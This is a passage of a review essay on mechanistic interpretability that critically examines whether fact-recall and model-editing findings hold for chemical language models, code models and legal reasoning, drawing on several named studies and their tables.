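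Three studies have used SAEs to look inside such models. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained their own 25-million-parameter model to write SMILES strings one token at a time. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) studied SMI-TED, which compresses a molecule into a single vector of 768 numbers and rebuilds the string from it. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied MolFormer, which reads a whole string at once.

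| Study | Data | SAE features | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varadi and colleagues | About 300 million purchasable molecules to train the model | 2,048 to 8,192 per layer | Disabled attention heads, steered along a bonding direction, added SAE features |
| Cohen and colleagues | 5 million molecules to train the SAE | 6,144 for the whole-molecule vector | Removed SAE features, shown in a few examples |
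| Kenneth and colleagues | A tenth of 1.1 billion molecules to train the model | Several layers | None: matched features to chemical labels |

### Keeping a string valid

The best causal evidence concerns grammar. In C1CCCCC1, the second "1" has to match the first. Similarly, every opening parenthesis in a string needs a closing one. Varadi and colleagues measured how much each head attends to the correct opening symbol. They then disabled heads one at a time and checked how many of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. Nearly all were valid before any change, and disabling a randomly chosen head left an average of 90.3% valid.

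For rings, a researcher who looked only at attention patterns would have picked the less important of two heads. A head in layer 2 gave 30.7% of its attention to the correct opening digit of a ring, but 79.6% of strings were still valid when it was disabled. A head in layer 1 gave the opening digit only 3.3% of its attention, yet disabling it left 25.4% of strings valid. For branches, a single head both gave 49.0% of its attention to the opening parenthesis and mattered for the output, with 63.7% of strings valid when it was disabled.

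Varadi and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations how many more bonds each atom can form. A probe at layer 3 was right 99.08% of the time. The task is often easy, though, because when the model first reads an atom, the string has usually bonded it only to the previous atom, so the element and the preceding bond symbol often determine the answer. The researchers then shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction. This made single bonds less likely and double and triple bonds more likely, so the direction affects the output, but the shift rarely changed which bond the model chose.

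### Features for groups of atoms

Chemists classify molecules by recurring groups of atoms, and all three studies found SAE features that match such groups. Cohen and colleagues scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if a detector finds every example and raises no false alarms. For carbon atoms in triple bonds, the best feature scored 0.933 and the best single neuron 0.079. There are eight times as many SAE features as neurons, so a good match is more likely among the features, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

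Varadi and colleagues compared each feature's activity inside and outside a group of atoms in the same string:

score = (mean inside − mean outside) / standard deviation × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of the string that the group covers, so the score favors groups that cover about half of it. The researchers found one feature that responds to fluorine attached to an aromatic ring such as benzene, and only weakly to other fluorine atoms, so it depends on an atom's surroundings as well as the letter that represents it. In MolFormer, Kenneth and colleagues found features for pairs of atoms that several larger groups share, such as a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen.

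To test whether SMI-TED uses its features, Cohen and colleagues set a feature to zero and had the model rebuild the molecule. Removing the feature for a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) replaced that group with a chain of five carbons and left the rest of the molecule in place. They illustrate this intervention with only three features and give no success rate. The vector also has to encode every group in the molecule, because SMI-TED rebuilds the whole string from it.

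Cohen and colleagues argue that one feature represents how drugs act on the body and not just their structure. It activates for only three compounds, which act on the same receptors. But two of the three have very similar structures, and a search through 6,144 features could find such a group by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chemical Language Models* (2026) describes earlier analyses of chemical models as largely correlational. This is true of most of these feature labels, but not of the work on rings and branches.

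### Unusual strings and broken strings

CCO and OCC are two ways of writing the same molecule, so a model that represented the molecule rather than the text should produce nearly the same features for both. Kenneth and colleagues tested this by comparing features on canonical strings with those on valid rewritings of the same molecules. They also tested strings with errors, such as an extra token, an atom with too many bonds or a missing ending. The valid rewritings changed MolFormer's representations more than the errors did.

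They attribute this to features that track position. For example, one feature in layer 1 is more active on carbon atoms nearer the end of a string. Starting the string from a different atom moves many tokens at once, which changes the activations of these features, and the changes may then spread to later layers. The rewritten strings, though valid, also differed from MolFormer's training data, which contained only canonical strings.

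Rewriting a string can rearrange all of it, while many of the errors insert or duplicate a single token, so the result does not show that the model handles broken chemistry better than unusual spelling. Truncated strings and other syntax errors, which can change more of the text, had more variable effects. A fairer comparison would change the same number of tokens in both cases. One feature in the last layer became more active on both rewritten and invalid strings, so the model also seems to detect errors to some extent.

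Varadi and colleagues found that rewriting a molecule's string barely changed which features were active in the first layer of their model, with an overlap of about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell in deeper layers. In both models, features that look like chemical concepts can therefore depend on how the molecule is written, and a probe fitted to canonical strings might fail on others.

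### Why these features do not test fact recall

The standard account of recall concerns information that is missing from the prompt, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. The string C1CCCCC1 already contains a ring, which a model can detect by matching the two 1s. Even a perfect ring detector would therefore not help decide between accounts of where models store facts and how they retrieve them.

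Predicting how the body handles a drug seems closer to recall, because the string does not show whether the gut absorbs the drug. Kenneth and colleagues fitted simple linear models to MolFormer's SAE features for 21 such tasks. The SAE features gave the best results on 16 tasks, the model's original activations on four, and standard chemical measurements on one. But the researchers trained the linear models on measured outcomes, so the link between structure and absorption came from that data, and MolFormer only had to represent the structure.

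The number of bonds an atom can form is a partial exception. No string states that carbon normally forms four bonds, so the model must have learned it. But this is a rule about every carbon atom, like rules in physics or mathematics, rather than a separate fact about one named subject.

### The periodic table in general models

Elements are convenient for studying general models because they have short names and well-known properties. In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) asked small open models for melting points. Accuracy improved as models grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but every model gave a melting point for helium, which does not freeze at normal pressure. They tested only the models' answers, but their token analysis is useful for planning how to trace such facts. Common names like "iron" and "silver" are single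 tokens in every vocabulary they checked, while many other element names are split. However, these common names also have everyday uses, as in "iron will", so a model's associations with them may not be purely chemical.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked inside Llama models as they processed prompts about the first 50 elements. They proposed that the 70-billion-parameter model arranges the elements in a spiral:

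position = (cos θ, sin θ, *r*), where θ = 2π × group / 18

Here *r* is the atomic number and the group is the element's column in the periodic table. Elements in the same column, which tend to behave alike, sit at the same angle, and height increases with atomic number.

To test an arrangement of the elements, Lei and Cooper fitted a linear map between the model's activations and the elements' positions in that arrangement. They predicted each element's activation from its position and the activations of the other elements. They then inserted the predicted activation at layer 20 of 80, at the last token of a prompt that asks for an atomic number but names no element. If the model then gives roughly the right number, the arrangement captures information the model can use.

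| Arrangement | Answers within 2 of the right number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period (row) | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.76 |
| Spiral that widens as it rises | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Widening spiral, for plain numbers instead of elements | 48% | −0.49 |

Shuffling the angles greatly reduced the number of close answers, so the spiral's advantage does not come merely from having three dimensions. But the straight line has the best R², which measures how well the answers follow the true numbers overall. The spirals produce more close answers but also some larger errors, so which shape is best depends on the score used. The result for plain numbers also suggests that part of the spiral's success comes from how the model represents numbers in general.

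The elements are still a useful contrast with the athletes, whose sports the model had to memorize one by one. Lei and Cooper could estimate an element's activation from those of other elements because chemical properties follow a pattern, and the model's representation reflects at least some of that pattern.

Other results from Lei and Cooper fit the standard account, in which a model first gathers many attributes and then narrows them down. When a prompt asked for an element's atomic number, a probe could also read the element's group from the middle layers, though less well from later ones. However, Lei and Cooper probed only the last token of the prompt, while in the account of Geva and colleagues the gathering happens at the subject. Each element also appeared in 11 wordings. If the probe was trained on some wordings and tested on others, it could have memorized each element's group.

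### One drug under three names

*Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) is the closest test of the standard account. Saadi and Wang asked seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, about 896 approved drugs. Each question identified the drug by its common name, systematic chemical name or SMILES string. Some questions asked what condition the drug treats, which is a simple fact in the usual format. Others asked about structure, such as whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the models, the first of which has extra training in chemistry.

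| Model | Question | Common name | Systematic name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | Condition treated | 38.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | Benzene ring? | 76.7 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Condition treated | 39.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Benzene ring? | 65.5 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | Condition treated | 43.5 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | Benzene ring? | 71.0 | 88.6 | 84.3 |

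The common name works best when a model has to recall a fact, and structural notations work better when it can work out the answer from the input. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) also found that the best notation depends on the task. Systematic names were best or tied for best at matching molecules to descriptions in all 16 models they tested, while formats that list every atom and bond generally did better at counting hydrogen-bonding sites.

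The models often knew the right condition for a drug but could not retrieve it from the drug's SMILES string. Adding the common name to a SMILES question closed 92% to 99% of the gap in the six models tested. Failure to recognize the drug does not fully explain this gap. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could name 62 of the drugs from their strings, but even for these it gave the right condition only 3.2% of the time when asked with SMILES, compared with 40.3% when asked by name.

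Saadi and Wang also paired one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name. ChemDFM usually answered based on the name when asked to identify the molecule, and based on the string when asked about a benzene ring. So it seems to use the two identifiers separately, without first determining which molecule the question is about.

To look for the cause, they copied the residual stream at the last token of a question that used a drug's name into the same position of a question that used its SMILES string. They measured recovery as the percentage of the gap between the two questions that this closed, using the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct medical condition. At the best layer, average recovery ranged from 76% to 138% across the seven models, and that layer was always at least halfway through the model. Copying states from a drug with a different use made the right answer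 less likely.

The patch shows that the model reaches an internal state from which it can answer when given the drug's name, but not when given the string. It does not show where the model looked up the fact, because the state copied at the last token of the prompt may already contain the condition. The control, which copies a state from another drug, cannot rule this out because that state would carry the wrong condition. As in causal tracing, patching at the subject would be more informative, but Saadi and Wang did not patch there.

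### Editing a drug's use

Saadi and Wang also used ROME to edit false drug uses into four models. They made the edits using the drugs' common names, then asked about the same drugs by SMILES string. The edited models gave the new answer to the original prompt only 18% to 52% of the time, well below ROME's near-perfect scores on CounterFact. Part of the difference comes from stricter scoring, which required the new answer to appear in the text the model generated.

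An edit can also make a model give the new answer for drugs in general, so Saadi and Wang subtracted how often it appeared for other drugs:

specific transfer = new answer with SMILES − new answer for other drugs

In three of the four models, ROME edits did not reliably transfer to SMILES strings. In ChemDFM, for example, the new answer appeared 22.1% of the time with the edited drug's string and 19.8% of the time for other drugs. When the researchers added the common name back alongside the string, the new answer appeared 45.5% of the time.

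The standard account predicts this failure to transfer, because "aspirin" and its SMILES string would normally give ROME different keys. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with specific transfer of 13 percentage points. This is hard to explain, since the model could name fewer than 1% of the drugs from their SMILES strings.

Chemistry also makes it harder to confine an edit to one subject, because many molecules share groups of atoms. In *MolEdit*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Both contain a sulfonamide group, so correcting a model's knowledge of one might change its output for the other. The researchers edited models that translate between molecules and written descriptions, and checked whether each edit left the outputs for similar molecules unchanged. Their method, which applies an edit only to inputs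 that closely match it, preserved these outputs up to 12.0% better than earlier editors.

### An experiment that would test the account

A direct test would trace chemical and everyday facts in the same general-purpose model. Researchers could choose facts with short answers, such as the metal in rust and the country where the Colosseum stands. The two sets of facts would need to match in how often their subjects appear in text, how many tokens the subjects' names have and how confidently the model answers. None of the chemistry studies above makes this comparison.

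The researchers would then restore or patch states at the last token of each subject, block attention from the end of the prompt to the subject, and edit the facts. If the standard account holds for chemistry, early and middle MLP layers should matter at "rust" as they do at "Colosseum", and attention in later layers should carry the answer to the end of the prompt. If chemical facts depended on different positions or layers despite the matching, that would be much better evidence of a difference between fields than anything published on molecular features.

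The same experiment could explain why models fail on SMILES strings. Researchers could copy the model's state at the end of the word "ethanol" into the end of the string CCO, in layers before the answer becomes readable. If the model then recalled facts about ethanol, its later steps would be working normally, and the problem would be that the string had not started the lookup. Questions that can be answered from the string alone, such as how many carbon atoms ethanol has, would be a control, because the model could answer them without recalling facts about ethanol.

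## Do the findings hold for code?

Knowing a programming language has several parts. One is knowing its syntax, such as the rule that every opening parenthesis needs a closing one. Another is knowing how to use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A library's API (application programming interface) consists of the names of its functions and the arguments they take. A programmer also has to understand what a program does, for example that a loop in Python and a differently written loop in Java both add up a list of numbers.

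Only API knowledge looks much like a simple fact. The statement that NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, sorts an array with `np.sort` has a subject, a relation and an object. But the right answer can change with the version of the library. *CODEMENV* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2025) gives the example of `compare_chararrays`, which moved to a different part of NumPy between versions 1.26 and 2.0. Programmers also seldom prompt a model with a sentence like the one about `np.sort`. In a code editor, the model reads the existing code and supplies the next call, so the surrounding code takes the place of the subject. Two programs that need the same function may share almost no words.

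### Correcting an outdated function

PyTorch, a machine learning library, has deprecated `torch.svd()` in favor of `torch.linalg.svd()`, meaning that programmers should switch to the new function because a future version will remove the old one. Models trained on older code still suggest the old one. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing could correct this in three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

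They started from 145 known replacements in eight Python libraries and collected 65,596 real functions that call the new APIs. They cut off each function just before the call and kept it only if the model completed it with the old API three times out of three. This left 905 to 1,401 snippets per model, covering 82 replacements. For each edit, they measured four things:

- **Effectiveness:** does the model now complete the same snippet with the new API?
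- **Generalization:** does it do so when the snippet has different variable names and structure but the same behavior?
- **Portability:** does it do so in a different function where it previously used the old API?
- **Specificity:** does it still complete similar-looking but unrelated code with the same API as before?

Lin and colleagues compared ten methods. ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, which rewrite MLP weights in chosen layers. FT-L fine-tunes one MLP layer, while LoRA and its variant AdaLoRA adapt the attention parts of every layer. GRACE uses a lookup table, which A-GRACE extends, and MALMEN trains a second network to predict the weight changes. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the desired API.

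| Method | Effectiveness | Generalization | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| PMET | 5.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 96.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 85.2 |
| FT-L | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 96.9 |
| LoRA | 24.0 | 17.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
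| A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 97.8 |
| MALMEN | 53.8 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 61.2 |

The locate-then-edit methods hardly worked. Across the three models, their effectiveness was 0.3% to 9.4%, compared with 1.0% to 3.3% for the unedited models. AdaLoRA scored 98% to 99%, but it also changed about half of the model's completions of unrelated code.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the knowledge. They used the preceding lines of code as the key that locate-then-edit methods look up, and the line with the new API as the value. They argue that these methods are badly suited to the task because the link between code and the API it requires is much less explicit than the link between a subject and an object.

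This explanation fits the GRACE results well. GRACE also looks up an edit by its context, and in Qwen it almost always worked on the original snippet and almost never on a rewritten one. The explanation fits ROME less well, because ROME failed even on the snippet used to fit the edit, where the key should match whether or not the code has a clear subject. ROME also seems to have disrupted the model's output. The overlap between Qwen's completions and the correct line fell from 40.4 to 6.6 on a 0–100 scale. This may be because the target was a whole line of code, so a change fitted at one position had to produce many tokens in the right order.

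The choice of layers could also have contributed to the poor scores. Lin and colleagues did not trace API knowledge in these models. They edited the layers used in earlier benchmarks, layer 5 with ROME and layers 4–8 with the other three methods, although the models have 18, 24 and 36 layers. They report that other layers and settings made little difference in preliminary tests. However, FT-L changed only one MLP layer, later in the model, and its effectiveness was 57% to 89%. The poor scores are therefore evidence against ROME and related methods on this task, but not against the idea that MLP layers hold API knowledge.

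To use a function, a model must also get its arguments right. In different functions, Qwen edited with AdaLoRA gave the new name 71.4% of the time but reproduced the whole line, including the arguments, 11.7% of the time. An exact match is a strict standard, since other arguments might also be valid, but a one-token test of the name would miss this gap. Nearly all of the old APIs were already deprecated when the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen both names. If so, many of these edits changed which of two familiar functions a model used and did not have to teach it a new one.

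To reduce the side effects, Lin and colleagues restricted AdaLoRA to certain layers. They scored each layer by how strongly its weights affected the loss on the new API's tokens:

layer score = average of (∂loss/∂weight)² over the layer's weights

Lin and colleagues froze the layers that scored high for every API and edited the four or eight remaining layers that scored highest for the API in question. Specificity rose from 49–55% to 80–88%, and portability rose by 3 to 17 percentage points. They conclude that these layers store the knowledge specific to that API. But editing fewer layers would probably do less damage whichever layers were chosen, and Hase and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer from a successful edit that the edited layers store the knowledge. Freezing more of the shared layers did improve specificity when the number of edited layers stayed the same, so the choice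 of layers matters to some extent, and a comparison with randomly chosen layers would show how much.

An earlier benchmark gave similar results on slightly larger models. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six editing methods on 21,055 requests for short pieces of Python and 16,020 requests to describe existing code. Most methods did worse than they do on general language models, and all of them did worse when the answer was code than when it was a description in English. One method, GRACE, almost never recognized a reworded request for code. The paper also introduced A-GRACE, which adds an encoder trained to recognize rewordings and raised the average success on reworded requests to 76.63%.

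That improvement was limited in Lin and colleagues' stricter tests. In Qwen, A-GRACE gave the new API in 88.3% of rewritten snippets but only 47.6% of different functions.

### Switching off knowledge of an API

*Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models store API knowledge in specific parts of the MLP layers and that it can be edited there. The edits consisted of switching neurons off, so this conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of locate-then-edit methods.

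The researchers studied CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, each with 2.7 billion parameters and 327,680 MLP neurons. For every neuron, they collected the 50 pieces of code that activated it most. In early layers, these pieces often shared a word, such as "frame". In later layers, they were more likely to share a topic, such as images or error handling. The researchers then selected neurons whose top 50 included a particular API and set those neurons' weights to zero.

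In CodeGen-Mono, this lowered accuracy on the token right after `np.` from 61.06% to 41.07%. On lines that did not use NumPy, accuracy fell only from 61.53% to 58.10%. Across eight tests in Python, Go and Java, accuracy fell by 7 to 32 percentage points on the chosen API or function and by 1 to 11 points on other code.

These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues because it is easier to damage a model's knowledge than to replace it with something specific. Haider and colleagues switched off neurons throughout the model and counted any sizable drop as a success. Lin and colleagues changed one to five layers and needed the model to then produce a particular function name. The prompts also differed. A prompt ending in `np.` names the library, which can serve as a subject, while the snippets about deprecated functions left the model to work out which function was needed.

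The evidence that NumPy knowledge is concentrated in a few neurons is weak. The search for NumPy matched 114,020 neurons, more than a third of the total, perhaps partly because the printed search pattern would also match ordinary words such as "input". Haider and colleagues say that they switched off only a small percentage of neurons, but do not say how many. They also did not check whether this spares other libraries, which would be a better control than code in general. After the intervention, CodeGen-Mono still chose the right continuation of `np.` about two thirds as often as before, so the method would not be enough to remove the knowledge.

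### Counting parentheses

Completing syntax often requires no stored fact about a particular subject, because the prompt already contains the information needed to finish the line. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) tested CodeLlama-7B on 168 unfinished lines such as `print(str(1`, which needs two closing parentheses. The model has single tokens for two, three and four closing parentheses, so it must get the count right in one prediction. It did so 88% of the time.

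Miller and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each of the 32 layers as though it were the final state. The correct token typically became the top candidate at layer 25 when the line needed two parentheses, but it did so only in the last layers when the line needed three or four. Attention generally contributed at least as much as the MLP layers to favoring the correct token over one with too few parentheses.

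Two attention heads attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open, but had different effects. The head in layer 30 raised the score of the correct number of parentheses. The head in layer 27 always raised the score of two parentheses, which helped when two was correct and hurt when the line needed three or four.

A large role for attention makes sense in a task that depends on earlier tokens, and attention heads play a similar role in chemical models, where they close rings. But the researchers, who call their findings preliminary, measured only what each component adds directly to the final score. This method could miss the contribution of early MLP layers, as it could in Keng and Sun's work on medical jargon. Disabling the two heads would better test whether the model depends on them.

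### Neurons for languages and layers for meaning

A method that works on human languages may fail on programming languages. LAPE finds neurons that are active for one human language and seldom for others. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and five programming languages. When the researchers switched off the supposed Python neurons, the model's success rate fell by 7.7% on Python tasks and by 36.4% on JavaScript tasks. Switching off the supposed Java neurons slightly improved its results on Java tasks. Yin and colleagues think that programming languages share too many words and constructs for this method to work.

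They developed a score that also takes into account how much a neuron affects the model's errors:

score = average of |activation| × |∂loss/∂activation|

A neuron counted as specific to a language if it was among the highest-scoring neurons and its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. The table shows the percentage of coding problems that Llama solved within three attempts.

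| Language | Neurons switched off | Before | After | After switching off as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

Switching off 315 of Llama's roughly 1.4 million neurons nearly eliminated its ability to write Go and left its Python almost unchanged. Its Python neurons are less specific, since switching them off also reduced success in JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript, but they were also not much more important to Python than random neurons. Success in Python fell from 76.8% to 43.9%, compared with 54.9% when random neurons were switched off. As with simple facts, a finding about one model's components may not apply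 to another's.

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what a program does regardless of how it is written. They compared average activations for a function before and after renaming its variables, and for functions that solve the same problem in different languages. Similarity was highest, or nearly so, in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen. A linear probe for each token's grammatical role was least accurate in the same ranges. The researchers call these layers "concept layers".

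High similarity alone doesn't justify that name, since two unrelated programs might also have similar activations in those layers. In a separate test that gives better evidence, the researchers used the activations to decide whether two programs do the same thing. This worked best at layer 9 in Llama, with an F1 of 0.823, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly. Information about a program's behavior can therefore be decoded from the middle layers, but nobody changed it there to test whether the model uses it to write code.

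### How budget and probe affect the result

Code models tend to write Python when a prompt doesn't specify a language. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small group of components behind this preference. Its subtitle, "Budget and Probe Decide What Looks Localised", refers to two choices researchers make before they see any results. The budget is the number of components the search may consider, and the probe is the set of prompts used to measure the behavior.

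Kumar and colleagues wrote matched pairs of prompts. Each contains a language label and a short example function, followed by the same label again, so the next token has to begin a new function. In Python that token is `def`, and in Rust it is `fn`. They measured the model's preference as

preference = P(tokens that open Rust code) − P(tokens that open Python code)

The separation is the preference on the Rust prompt minus the preference on the Python prompt, and its maximum is 2. They did the same for C# and PHP. The search for a circuit, meaning a group of components responsible for the preference, had four steps:

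1. Replace the output of each attention head or MLP layer with its average, one at a time, and rank the components by how much the preference for the target language falls.
2. Keep the top 12 or the top 40. This number is the budget.
3. Copy the activations of these components from the Rust run into the Python run, and look for a smaller set with at least 90% of the group's effect.
4. Compare the effect of that set with the effects of 30 random sets of the same size.

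| Measurement on base models | Labeled prompts, budget 12 | Labeled prompts, budget 40 | Existing programs, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 1.49 to 1.83 | 1.49 to 1.83 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Circuits that beat random sets | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Steering makes the target language the top prediction | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

The method finds a circuit in six of the 15 combinations of model and language with a budget of 40, but with a budget of 12, a researcher would reasonably conclude that the preference is not localized. For PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the smaller search found nothing better than random, while the larger one found a circuit that shifted the preference by 1.25, or 71% of the separation. This circuit has only four components, so its size doesn't explain why the smaller search missed it. Some of the four probably ranked too low in the first step, which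 disables components one at a time and can underrate a component when others can compensate for its loss.

The larger budget's results are also weaker than the count of six suggests. Four of the circuits shift the preference by less than 0.07, and the circuit for C# in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B includes 39 of the 40 candidates. Only the PHP circuit in Qwen is small and has a large effect. The researchers also appear to have selected and tested the circuits on the same 64 pairs of prompts, built from four templates, so the effects of some weaker circuits may not replicate on other code.

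The probe has an even larger effect. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the measurement on matched pairs of existing programs, the separation fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01. These programs were cut off wherever a matched pair happened to end, where a language keyword could seldom come next. There was almost no preference for an intervention to change, so the failure to find a circuit there is not evidence for or against one.

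These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yin and colleagues, because the two groups tested different things. Yin and colleagues found neurons that a model needs to write Go, while Kumar and colleagues looked for components that could make a model switch from Python to another language. A component can be necessary for writing a language without being sufficient to make the model switch to it. Kumar and colleagues also worked with attention heads and whole MLP layers, which may be too coarse to isolate a few hundred neurons.

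Other localization results depend on similar choices. Khwaja and colleagues patched about ten layers at a time when they studied drug classes, and Keng and Sun removed the 20 best components when they studied medical jargon. Researchers who report that some technical knowledge is spread throughout a model may have considered too few components. A report that it is localized may hold only for prompts that force an answer at a known position, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, which would make fields much easier to compare.

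### What transfers to code?

Researchers have found neurons that respond to particular programming topics, and they have decoded a program's behavior from some layers. But LAPE's failure shows that a method developed on ordinary text can pick out the wrong neurons for code, so researchers should check its results by intervening on those neurons.

None of these studies traced both APIs and landmarks in one model, so it is unknown whether the same layers and token positions matter for both. Prompts that name a library and a task, such as sorting an array with NumPy, would be close enough to simple facts for a fair comparison. Researchers could then remove the task description, leaving only the surrounding code, to see whether the important positions change.

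The steps of fact recall probably apply to some programming knowledge. Once a prompt has named a library, the model could look up the library's functions much as it looks up a landmark's city, though nobody has tested this. If the model has to infer the right function from the surrounding code, it must first work out what the program is meant to do. To close parentheses, the model has to keep track of which ones are open in the prompt, and the standard account of fact recall does not cover this.

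ROME and similar editing methods have not transferred to correcting a model's use of deprecated APIs. Fine-tuning can correct this, but it often changes unrelated code or fails in new functions. Switching off neurons can nearly eliminate a model's ability to write Go, but in the NumPy experiment it left most of the targeted knowledge intact. As with medical knowledge, a developer should test any removal on new cases, such as unfamiliar programs that need the removed knowledge.

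## Do the findings hold for law?

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 16-year-old buying a paid online membership to show how the same facts lead to different legal answers in different places. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian approves it. In California, the minor can cancel it up to a reasonable time after reaching adulthood (FindLaw, *California Code, Family Code*). In Germany, a parent normally has to agree before or after the purchase.

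The German answer changes if the minor pays with money that a parent gave them to spend freely, because section 110 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) then makes the contract valid from the start. A lawyer therefore has to know which country's law applies, and to recognize that the pocket money matters and the type of membership probably does not.

A model can look up the Space Needle's city from its name, but to find the legal status of "a minor's contract", it has to combine the phrase with a jurisdiction, which the user may not have named. According to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a chatbot's guess about the jurisdiction depends on the language of the question, and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. Yang and colleagues found that even when the question names the jurisdictions, models can often pick the right set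 of conclusions but fail to match each one to its legal system.

### Scoring neurons on legal questions

The broadest study of law so far, *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026), looked for the neurons that seven open models need for seven tests. Three are multiple-choice tests of law. LexEval covers Chinese law, the part of LexGLUE used in the study covers US case law, and LEXAM (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) has exam questions on Swiss, European and international law in English and German. The other four tests are GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams), PIQA (physical common sense) and WMT19 (translation).

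The researchers gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the right answer:

score = activation × ∂P(right answer)/∂activation

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, and the probability of the right answer rises by 0.03 for each unit of activation. The neuron's score is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so switching it off should lower the probability by about six percentage points. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the probability changes linearly with activation. "Neuron" here also includes the numbers in an attention head's queries and keys, which determine the positions the head reads from, and in its values, which determine what it copies.

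For each test, Onami and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over training questions and selected the top 0.5% of neurons, between 1,305 and 9,338 depending on the model. They set those neurons to zero on new questions. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top neurons off | Random neurons off |
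|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LexEval | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | LEXam | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | LexEval | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | LEXam | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LexGLUE | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIQA | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

Onami and colleagues conclude that the top neurons are highly influential and that random ones hardly matter. The first conclusion is mostly right, but the scores after suppression are too low to show a loss of legal knowledge. A model that had forgotten all law but could still choose an option would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. On PIQA, which has two options, it would get half right, yet six of the seven models scored below 3%. Four models also scored zero on translation, which the researchers graded by overlap with a reference text. The most likely explanation is that the models stopped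 producing usable answers.

Some models had this problem before the researchers changed anything. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on PIQA, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.2%. In 13 of the 21 combinations of model and legal test, the model did better with random neurons switched off than with none switched off. Switching off random neurons is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of law, so it probably changed how often the scoring could recognize the model's answers. To separate the two effects, researchers could report how many answers were recognized and compare the probabilities of the listed options directly.

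### Is there a legal set of neurons?

The effects on other tests are better evidence of specialization. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, switching off the top neurons for one test tended to have little effect on scores for the others, so the models had not stopped working altogether. In the two Qwen models, it brought scores on nearly every test close to zero. Scores also collapsed across tests in Llama and OLMo, except when the neurons switched off were those for GSM8K or, in OLMo, LexGLUE.

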